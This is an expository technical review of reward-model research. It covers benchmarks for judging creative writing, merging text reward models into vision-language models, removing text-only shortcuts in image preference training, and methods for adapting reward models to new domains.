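*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test taste separately from error detection. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts for stories, poems, speeches, advertisements and other texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better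 one, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The pairs are matched fairly loosely. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A rating of 1 also covered flaws such as awkward word choice or an answer in the wrong language, so some pairs probably test for these flaws as well as taste.

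The table shows pairwise accuracy for five of the seven reward models. The generative ones write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese | Fiction: English / Chinese | Promotional: English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% | 62.9% / 55.9% | 60.0% / 46.7% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% | 49.0% / 52.2% | 56.3% / 43.8% |
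| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% / 56.5% | 50.9% / 45.7% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% / 71.7% | 61.5% / 45.7% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 89.6% / 86.4% | 76.0% / 56.1% |

The four scalar models averaged 52.7% over both languages, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from guessing. That is fair for most of them but not for RM-Mistral, whose 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far outside sampling error. (The English results for the two scalar models missing from the table are almost identical in every genre, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

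*Beyond Correctness* compares the average for scalar reward models with 81.8% for generative ones, but only one generative model reached that figure. The three generative models averaged 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Reasoning can't fully explain the scores, because the two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models both reason but differ by 25 points in English. The 14 language models prompted as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with built-in reasoning did no better than the others.

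Accuracy varied widely by genre, but the most extreme figures come from very small samples. One model's 18% on Chinese poetry is consistent with two correct answers out of 11. The weakness on Chinese promotional writing is more credible, since all five models in the table did worse on it than on English promotional writing. Overall, neither language was consistently harder.

### Learning from readers' votes

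WritingPreferenceBench tests existing reward models but doesn't show whether they could learn the task. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. They made 43,827 training pairs from older stories and 2,480 test pairs from stories posted since 2023, treating the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one.

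Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers controlled for other factors. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the upvote totals of the two stories in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The preferred story also had to be the one posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes. In the remaining pairs, the preferred story was longer 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

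Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge, was right on 58% of the test pairs, and the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right on 73%. A scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78% after training on the story pairs, and a generative model that answered with a single letter did about equally well. Accuracy fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained generative models to reason first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1.

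They also tested the scalar model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers then compared the stories that the scalar model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and chose the highest-scoring one 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. This is a small margin between the two extremes of 64 stories. The scalar model had learned from stories by people, which probably vary more than those from two related language models.

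### Requests for a particular style

In both benchmarks, one response counts as better for everyone. *RMGAP* instead pairs each of four responses with its own prompt, so the best response depends on the request. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. The mathematics and code were checked to ensure that responses in the wrong style were still correct.

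*RMGAP* tested 24 models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, at 70.0%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank responses, was the best at picking the right response out of four, at 49.3%, where guessing gives 25%. If scores are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 70% should become about 47% in a one-in-four test, so the format alone explains the difference. *RMGAP* instead treats the second figure as evidence of a separate weakness in best-of-N selection.

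Each prompt also came in three wordings with the same meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time. A developer who wants stable rewards would prefer the Skywork model, even though the two are about equally accurate.

Disagreement between readers doesn't explain these results, because the prompt includes the user's preference. However, language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and no readers gave their preferences. *RMGAP* therefore measures whether a reward model follows a stated preference, and a model could do this well but still be poor at predicting what readers enjoy.

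### What a single score can represent

When the prompt doesn't mention the reader's taste, a scalar reward model has to give each story one score for everyone. If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, above B's. The gap is the same whether 70% of readers love A and 30% hate it, or every reader finds the choice difficult and picks A 70% of the time. In either case, best-of-N selection always picks A over B, even for readers who prefer B.

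With three stories, a single score can even fail to represent the majority. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank the stories as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Readers' preferences can form a cycle. For example, two thirds of readers might prefer story A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A reward model that gives each story a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, because the scores put the stories in a fixed order. Any such order matches the majority on at most two of the three pairs, so the model's average accuracy is at most (67% + 67% + 33%) / 3, or 56%. A model that compares two stories directly could reach 67%. No one seems to have measured how common such cycles are in writing preferences.

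Information about the reader can raise the ceiling on accuracy, because some disagreement that a single-score model treats as noise is predictable. If the 70% were general readers and the 30% were literary critics, a reward model that was told the reader's group could predict every choice. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that such groups exist. It estimated how much various textual features mattered to each reader, then used those estimates to sort the readers into two clusters. General readers mostly fell into one cluster and critics and other experts into the other, while literature students were spread across both.

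### Polish, noisy labels or no shared standard

Reward models might do badly on creative writing because chat training led them to reward polish and clear structure instead of what readers enjoy. The labels might also be too noisy for any model to predict well, or readers might have no shared standard for a model to learn.

Noisy labels reduce accuracy. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs of Reddit stories matched without regard to posting time, and it reached only 65% on the *LitBench* test. Training on about a million pairs that controlled for time but not length gave 70%, and the resulting model strongly preferred longer stories. The stricter set was much smaller but gave better results than either.

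Noise in the test labels limits every model equally. One model scored 82% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, so noise can't explain why others scored 53%. Noise also moves accuracy towards chance, so a result well below chance means that the model consistently favours writing that readers tend to like less.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested models on five sets of writing comparisons, four labelled by experts. On one set that compared writing by people with writing by language models, GPT-4o ranked only 7.5% of the pairs correctly. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model got 90% on the same set, so chat training doesn't always make a model prefer machine-written prose. But the Skywork model got only 34% on pairs in which people had written both paragraphs. Its average over the five sets was 60.5%, compared with 93% on the original RewardBench.

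*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on choosing the best of four stories. Four of the eight dedicated reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, with one at 15%. Existing models did worst when a person had written the best story. Training on about 100,000 story pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score from 53.5% to 75.0%. Some pairs came from readership counts on a Chinese literary site, and others compared a person's story with a language model's rewrite. The test labels came mostly from votes by four language models, which people then checked, so the labels may partly reflect the taste of language models.

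These gains from training are hard to explain unless readers share some standard. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that standard directly. They divided preferences into what a program can check, what written criteria can describe, what readers share but can't easily put into words, and a remainder of noise and personal taste. To estimate the first three, they compared predictions from programs, from programs combined with criteria scored by a language model, and from a model trained on the texts.

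On upvotes for r/WritingPrompts stories, the programs and written criteria together reached an AUROC of 0.665, and the model trained on the texts reached 0.792. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%.

The remaining 43% may include cues that have nothing to do with quality. Correcting for 70 such cues moved the text-trained model's AUROC towards 0.73, still clearly above the criteria's result. Better prompts, larger judges and more criteria didn't close the gap. When the two methods picked different stories for the same prompt, the text-trained model's pick was the readers' favourite about one and a half times as often as the criteria's pick.

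This may explain why written reasoning lowered accuracy in *LitBench*. A model that has to justify its choice may rely too much on qualities that are easy to name, such as vivid imagery. The kind of reasoning may matter too. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues trained one generative reward model to consider many criteria and another to work through a problem before judging. They tested both on subjective comparisons, most of which weren't about creative writing. After the first stage of training, the model that considered many criteria was right 69.3% of the time and the other 65.9%, but after reinforcement learning both reached 71.0%.

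A standard that one audience shares may not hold for another. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small model called WQRM on 1,000 paragraphs that language models had written and experts had edited, treating the edited version as better. WQRM averaged 74.3% across their five test sets but scored only 51.0% on the one labelled by Chatbot Arena users. It scored 24.0% on the four-story test in *StoryAlign*, no better than guessing. Those stories were longer than its training paragraphs, which may partly explain the low score.

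The evidence therefore fits the first explanation best, provided that explanation covers more than polish. Reward models trained on chat learn preferences that differ from those of story readers, and training on suitable comparisons can correct much of the mismatch. Noise and real disagreement limit this correction, and each audience may need its own comparisons.

### People's judgments of the resulting writing

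A reward model that is more accurate on existing pairs doesn't necessarily lead to better writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit that WQRM scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. Individual writers agreed with WQRM more often when its scores for two versions were further apart. They preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the gap was less than half a point, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points.

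In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used their reward model to train a policy. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters, and added pairs on which several language models agreed. On 500 other pairs judged by screenwriters, their generative reward model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model with the same 32-billion-parameter backbone. The two types tied in *LitBench*, but the generative model may have done better here because it also learned from reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

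The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a large collection of stories. For each prompt it wrote several continuations, and the reward model compared each with one chosen at random. A continuation earned +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. Annotators then compared the resulting policy with others on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Preferred the new policy | Tie | Preferred the other |
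|---|---|---|---|
| The policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A policy trained with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In the second comparison, the researchers also weighted the rewards differently for the two policies. With the same weighting for both, annotators still preferred the policy trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. A reward model that disagreed with screenwriters on nearly a third of pairs was therefore still useful for training, probably because many of its errors cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. The win over Gemini is weaker evidence about the reward, since the policy had also had extra training on stories.

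Training only on a reward for good writing can also weaken instruction following. In *RLMR* (2025), people judged 200 samples from policies trained either with a writing reward model alone or with that model plus a check that the text met the prompt's constraints. The policy trained on the writing reward alone followed instructions less well, and its content was also judged to be worse.

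## Text-trained reward models judging answers about images

Suppose a user shares a photo and asks what is still on the tray. One response mentions two portions of fries, and another mentions some fries and two hot dogs. Both are fluent and plausible, so a judge needs the photo to tell which is better. A reward model trained on text has never had to check a response against a picture. But text preference pairs are far more plentiful than pairs with images, so developers want to reuse what a model learned from them.

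### How a reward model reads an image

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, an adapter and a language backbone. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors that represent features such as colour and shape. The adapter converts these vectors into a form the backbone can use. In InternVL2, a linear layer converts the vectors, and the backbone processes them together with the word vectors. In Llama 3.2 Vision, extra attention layers let the backbone use the image vectors while it processes the text.

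Developers have three main ways to obtain a reward model for answers about images. The simplest is to have a vision-language model write a caption of the image and give it to a text reward model along with the question and response. The text model then can't check claims about anything the caption omits, and it will score the response as if any mistakes in the caption were true. The second way is to merge the weights of a text reward model into a vision-language model, which requires no training. The third is to train a vision-language model on preference pairs that include images, but these pairs are expensive to collect.

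### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combined Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, with text reward models from the Tulu series. All of them descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so their language layers have matching weights. The basic method scales each model's change from this shared base and adds both changes to it:

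θ_merged = θ_base + λ(θ_vision − θ_base) + λ(θ_reward − θ_base).

(The formula printed in the paper omits the first θ_base.) Suppose the language layers had only two weights, with these values:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Vision-language model | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Text reward model | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The vision-language model's change is (0.4, −0.1) and the reward model's is (−0.1, 0.6). With λ = 1, the merged weights are (1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1, 2.0 − 0.1 + 0.6) = (1.3, 2.5). With λ = 0.5, they are (1.15, 2.25), the average of the two models' weights, which halves each model's change.

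The two changes in this example partly cancel because they have opposite signs. A variant called TIES drops the smallest changes and, where signs conflict, keeps only those in the stronger direction. Another, DARE, randomly drops a share of the changes and scales up the rest.

The merged model takes its encoder and adapter from the vision-language model and its scoring layer from the reward model. Meta kept the language layers frozen while training the adapter, so θ_vision − θ_base reflects only ordinary instruction tuning. The encoder and adapter process the images, so merging works only if the merged language layers can still use their output.

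The table shows accuracy for a merge with Tulu 2.5 on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs about images. The last column gives the share of correct answers on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, when each method picks from eight responses.

| Method | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | TextVQA, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model alone | 43.2% | 31.4% | 54.1% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
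| Llama 3.2 Vision, prompted | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Caption given to the text reward model | 44.8% | 37.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| Merged by weighted average | 39.3% | 52.3% | 54.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| Merged by adding changes | 48.6% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Merged by adding changes, with DARE | 49.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Same model, image removed | 44.8% | 38.3% | 58.8% | 44.5% | 36.2% |
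| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.2% |

Merging helped most with hallucinations, meaning claims about things that aren't in the image. On the question about the tray, the text reward model scored the correct answer 0.57 and the wrong answer, which mentions hot dogs, 1.21. This implies a 65% probability that the wrong answer is better. The DARE merge scored the correct answer 2.59 and the wrong one 0.63, which implies an 88% probability that the correct answer is better.

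These gains overstate how well the merged model judges images in general, because the benchmark's pairs were unusually hard for small models. To choose merging settings, Li, Lin and colleagues used 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, a hallucination dataset that hadn't been filtered in the same way. The best DARE setting ranked 56.5% of those pairs correctly, which is only slightly better than guessing, though the labels came from another model and some may have been wrong.

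A merge with the newer Tulu 3 reward model scored higher on VL-RewardBench, at 65.4%, but on TextVQA it picked a correct answer only 36.1% of the time, well below random choice. A developer would therefore need to test a merged model on the intended task before using it.

### VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucinations, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. For the general and hallucination pairs, they started with existing preference data and kept only pairs that four small vision-language models all misjudged. People then checked the labels. The filtering explains why many models score below the 50% expected from guessing. One of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, got 19.1% on hallucinations. The text reward model's 31.4% suggests that the small models often chose whichever response sounded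 better.

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for example, misjudged 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. But the perception pairs went through a filter that the reasoning pairs didn't, so the comparison makes perception look worse than it is. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

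*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs that weren't selected for this kind of failure. They cover correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. The visual questions are the closest to a test of perception, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 85.6% of them correctly, compared with 68.6% in mathematics and 65.1% in coding.

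The safety section combines two different tasks. In the first, the question is whether a meme is hateful, and no model scored above 61%. In the second, the question is about a person in an image, such as whether they are rich or poor, and the better response is "unclear". Llama 3.2 11B chose that response only 20.9% of the time. This is a preference for definite answers more than a failure to see the image, and it resembles text reward models' preference for compliance over refusal. The public version of the benchmark omits the memes for licensing reasons, so later safety scores mostly measure bias.

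The next table combines results from *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) with those of a scalar model from *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first three score columns are from VL-RewardBench and the others are from Multimodal RewardBench, all in percent.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Knowledge | Safety (bias) | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
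| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 69.7 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Scalar model on Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.8 | 78.4 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 42.9 | 84.3 |
| MSRL 8B, generative | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead on reasoning and knowledge, but two much smaller trained models beat it by over 20 points on general requests. Part of their advantage may come from familiarity with the data, since VL-RewardBench took pairs from VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and the scalar model's training data included both datasets. The scalar model scored 42.9% on bias, so its strength elsewhere helped little with a preference that its training data probably didn't cover.

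Scores on VL-RewardBench rose quickly. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported 65.8% overall for a seven-billion-parameter scalar model in January 2025. By March 2026, *Rationale Matters* (2026) reported 75.2% overall and 93.1% on hallucinations for a generative model trained to write its own judging criteria.

### Ranking responses without the image

Training on images doesn't guarantee that a reward model uses them. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used three preference datasets to train scalar reward models built on InternVL2-8B. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled the pairs. In POVID, the worse responses were good ones with false details added, and in RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The researchers then removed the images, either at test time only or in both training and testing.

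| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that had never received an image ranked 99.5% of the POVID pairs correctly, apparently because the added details were often irrelevant to the question, which made them easy to spot from the text alone. Length explains some of the results, but accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths of better and worse responses.

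These shortcuts transferred badly. When Li, Wen and colleagues tested each image-trained model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The POVID model got only 47.8% on RLHF-V. Length may have contributed, since the better response was longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's. The amount of data mattered much less. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

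To link the losses to text-only shortcuts, the researchers split each new test set by whether a text-only model trained on the same data judged each pair correctly. The image-trained model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those the text-only model got right. This is strong evidence that the two models share shortcuts, but some of the gap would appear even if they didn't, because pairs with wrong labels or subtle differences are hard for both.

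Their repair trains the two models side by side and gives each pair the weight

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text),

where L_text and L_image are the Bradley-Terry losses of the text-only model and the model with images. Suppose the text-only model assigns a 95% probability to the correct order of one pair and the other model assigns 90%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.11, so the weight is about 0.33. On a second pair the probabilities are 20% and 60%, the losses are 1.61 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.76. Pairs that the text alone can't settle therefore count for more. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

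Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data by only 1.2 points. When the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V chose among 64 responses, the score on MM-Vet, a test of visual skills, fell from 43.4 without selection to 39.9. With reweighting, it was 44.5. But reweighting can't create visual evidence. If every pair in a dataset is easy to rank from the text, all the pairs get low weights and the model has little to learn from.

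Another approach is to construct pairs that differ in one visual fact. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) edited captions, changing a red fence to a blue one, for example, and trained a linear scoring layer on a frozen Qwen3-VL model to prefer the original. When they used captions of other images as the worse responses instead, the layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench, because it had learned length and style. The choice of edits also mattered, since two layers trained on different halves of the edits had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

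Policies can take the same shortcut. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model improved nearly four fifths as much from reinforcement learning without images as it did from training with real images.

### What carries over from text

Removing the image from the merged Tulu 3 model's input lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points on general requests (about seven pairs), 2.2 on reasoning and 18.4 on hallucinations. Much of what makes a general response helpful or a derivation coherent is in the text, so a preference learned from text can still rank such responses. Judging hallucinations depends more on the image, because the text can't show whether, for example, there are hot dogs on the tray.

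Wang and colleagues tested the contribution of text preferences during training. They first trained an InternVL3.5 model on 400,000 text pairs with its vision encoder frozen, then on 20,000 pairs with captions in place of images, and finally on 20,000 with the real images or videos. Between the last two stages, they taught the model to reproduce its caption-based judgments when it had the image. Leaving out the text stage lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench as follows:

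| Category | Full training | Without the text stage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75.4% | 62.7% | 12.7 |
| Hallucination | 78.2% | 73.4% | 4.8 |
| Reasoning | 74.2% | 70.2% | 4.0 |

General requests benefited most, which fits the idea that the ability to judge helpfulness and style carries over from text to images. The smaller gain on reasoning suggests that the ability to judge reasoning carries over only partly. The text stage also included practice in writing explanations, so the preference data may not account for all of the improvement.

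Razin and colleagues' formula for the linear head may explain why visual accuracy benefits less. Text pairs have no picture, so training on them can't change the head's weight on a hidden-vector entry that represents whether a response matches a picture. But if the backbone uses the same entry for agreement with documents and pictures, learning to prefer faithful summaries would also help with images. The merged models' use of the image hints at some such overlap, though none of these studies measured it directly.

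Text preferences may also help with video. Wang and colleagues' full method ranked 85.5% of pairs about video content correctly, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary generative reward model that used the same multimodal preference data. They didn't test the text stage separately on video, so the caption and distillation stages may have produced some of the gain.

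## Methods for adapting a reward model to a new domain

Merging and reweighting helped reward models score answers about images without large new datasets. Preference pairs are also scarce in many other domains, and researchers have proposed several methods for adapting reward models despite this shortage. Some need nothing from the new domain, while others need unlabelled text, a few hundred labelled examples, or a language model already trained on the subject.

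### Limiting how far training moves the backbone

Without data from the new domain, a developer can only change how the reward model learns from the old one. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the scoring layer, whose weights u are random at first. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the chosen response's hidden vector along u and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Early in training, this shifts the backbone in a direction unrelated to quality, which can damage pretrained features that a new domain would need.

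Their model, GRM, keeps the backbone's word-predicting layer alongside the scoring layer and trains both on the same hidden vectors:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss.

In the simplest version, the text loss falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability, so the hidden vectors must stay useful for predicting text while they adapt to preferences.

With a two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 40,000 training pairs, GRM raised accuracy in the old domain, measured on held-out pairs, from 68.8% to 71.5%. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. The gains were smaller with 400,000 pairs. Freezing the backbone completely gave worse results than ordinary training, so the backbone's weights need to change somewhat.

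GRM's gains on the original RewardBench are harder to interpret. With a Mistral 7B backbone and 40,000 pairs, the average rose from 68.2% to 78.3%, mostly because the Reasoning score rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But the Reasoning score also reached 79.7% with label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfidence, and fell to 43.6% with another small change to the loss. Because the score varies so much between similar training methods, GRM's gain is weak evidence of better judgment.

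Representation Anchoring, or ANCHOR, the method proposed in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ties the hidden vectors to their original values. During training it keeps a frozen copy of the backbone and adds a penalty to the preference loss:

penalty = λ × average squared difference between the two models' hidden vectors.

The average covers the response's tokens in the last layer. Running the frozen copy added about 14% to training time, and the developer discards the copy after training.

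The experiments used small reward models, trained on correct labels, to label training pairs for eight-billion-parameter ones. In one of the best cases, a Llama model was trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. ANCHOR raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on the Anthropic data and from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3.

The average gain was much smaller, at 0.9 points over plain training on the same labels across 24 tests on new datasets, and ANCHOR did worse in five of those tests. It gained 1.1 points on familiar data, so it doesn't seem to help with new data in particular. Models trained with ANCHOR still scored 5.45 points below models trained on the new dataset's own labels. Models trained on correct labels from the old dataset scored 5.22 points below that same baseline. ANCHOR therefore mostly made up for the loss caused by imperfect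 labels, and barely reduced the loss caused by the change of dataset.

A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, below the 59.4% of the small model that had labelled its training pairs. It remained below the small model at every anchoring strength. Training on the correct HelpSteer3 labels raised the score to only 58.4%, which suggests that the preferences in the two datasets partly differ.

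### Separating the effects of prompt and response

Mao and colleagues, who argue that the response can dominate a reward model's score, split the score gap between two responses into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They compute the gap under many other prompts, weighted by how likely each prompt is to produce those responses. A binary search then finds the prompt-free gap c for which

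average of σ(gap − c) = 1/2.

Suppose a pair of responses has a gap of 2 under its own prompt and gaps of 1 and 0 under two other prompts, with all three prompts weighted equally. Then c is 1, because σ(2 − 1), σ(1 − 1) and σ(0 − 1) average 1/2. Half of the original gap therefore comes from the responses alone. If the gaps were 2, −1 and −4, c would be −1. The responses alone would then favour the wrong answer, and the prompt would contribute 3 to the gap.

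At each step, the method trains on the pairs with a small or negative c and postpones the rest, which it reconsiders only a limited number of times. Pairs that a shortcut already ranks correctly therefore have less influence on training, much as the reweighting for images gave less weight to pairs that could be ranked from the text alone.

When the researchers trained a small model on data in which the longer response was better 80% of the time, the method raised its RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 ordinary pairs and an eight-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the average rose from 72% to 82%. But the 72% baseline is low, since Yang and colleagues list 84.7% for a reward model with the same backbone, trained conventionally on about 700,000 pairs. The main results don't include held-out pairs from the training data, so they don't show whether the method reduces accuracy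 on such pairs.

The split also assumes that the two parts add together. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be inaccurate, so they don't use the prompt-related part as the score. Related methods filter the hidden vectors instead of choosing pairs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses the vectors to remove details irrelevant to preferences, while *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates out attributes such as length and keeps those attributes from the scoring layer.

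### Aligning two domains with unlabelled text

Unlabelled responses from the new domain show what its text looks like, though not which responses are better. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use such text in a method called DIAL. It trains the backbone to give the old domain (the source) and the new one (the target) similar hidden vectors:

loss = preference loss on the source + W(source, target).

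W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source's hidden vectors to reproduce the target's distribution. DIAL estimates it with a critic, a small network d whose output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance:

W = maximum over d of (average d on source − average d on target).

Each step trains the critic to increase this difference and the backbone to reduce it. The preference loss also trains the reward model to score better responses above worse ones in the source domain.

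Suppose each hidden vector is a single number. In the source domain, worse responses lie at 0 and better ones at 2. In the target domain, they lie at 3 and 5, so the distance W between the domains is 3. If the backbone learns to shift the target responses down by 3, W becomes 0. A scoring layer that ranks 2 above 0 then ranks the target responses correctly too, without any target labels.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings with a two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The table gives average accuracies, except in the last row, which gives rank correlations with human scores. The "text loss" column is their version of GRM.

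| Source and target | Source only | With text loss | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.61 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Reddit answers rewritten formally to the originals | 0.671 | 0.65 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.75 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

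DIAL did as well on the translated answers as a model trained on labels in the target language. The conditions were favourable, because the target text was a machine translation of the same kind of Reddit answers and kept the same preference labels. On essays, where the task changed more, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap to a model trained on target labels.

Training with the text loss did worse than ordinary training in three of the four settings. Yang and colleagues got much better results with a similar backbone, so GRM's benefit seems to depend on the data or the tuning.

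DIAL can also adapt a reward model as the policy's responses shift during reinforcement learning. Wu and Choudhury repeatedly treated the policy's newest responses as unlabelled target text and adapted the reward model to them. On XSTest prompts, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model. They report only target accuracy in their main comparisons, so DIAL's effect on accuracy in the source domain is unclear. They also warn that training against a critic can be unstable.

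### Aligned domains with different standards

Matching the two distributions doesn't guarantee that better target responses end up next to better source responses. In the example with single numbers, the backbone could also move the target's worse responses from 3 to 2 and its better ones from 5 to 0. W would again be 0 and the preference loss on the source would be just as low, but the model would rank every target pair wrongly.

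Wu and Choudhury give the example of a task where the model must pick the odd one out. Each source list has four fruits and one vegetable, so the vegetable is correct, while each target list has four vegetables and one fruit. A reward model that has learned "not fruit" is always right in the source and always wrong in the target, even if the hidden vectors from the two domains match. They suggest using more varied target data, so that the model has to represent whether an item is the odd one out rather than whether it belongs to a particular category.

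They also prove a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × W(source, target),

where K limits how fast the score can change. The bound assumes that one true reward function applies in both domains, so it gives no protection when their standards conflict, as those of helpfulness and harmlessness data often do. A developer could detect a complete reversal with a few dozen labelled target pairs, since the model would get most of them wrong.

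### Checklists made from wrong solutions

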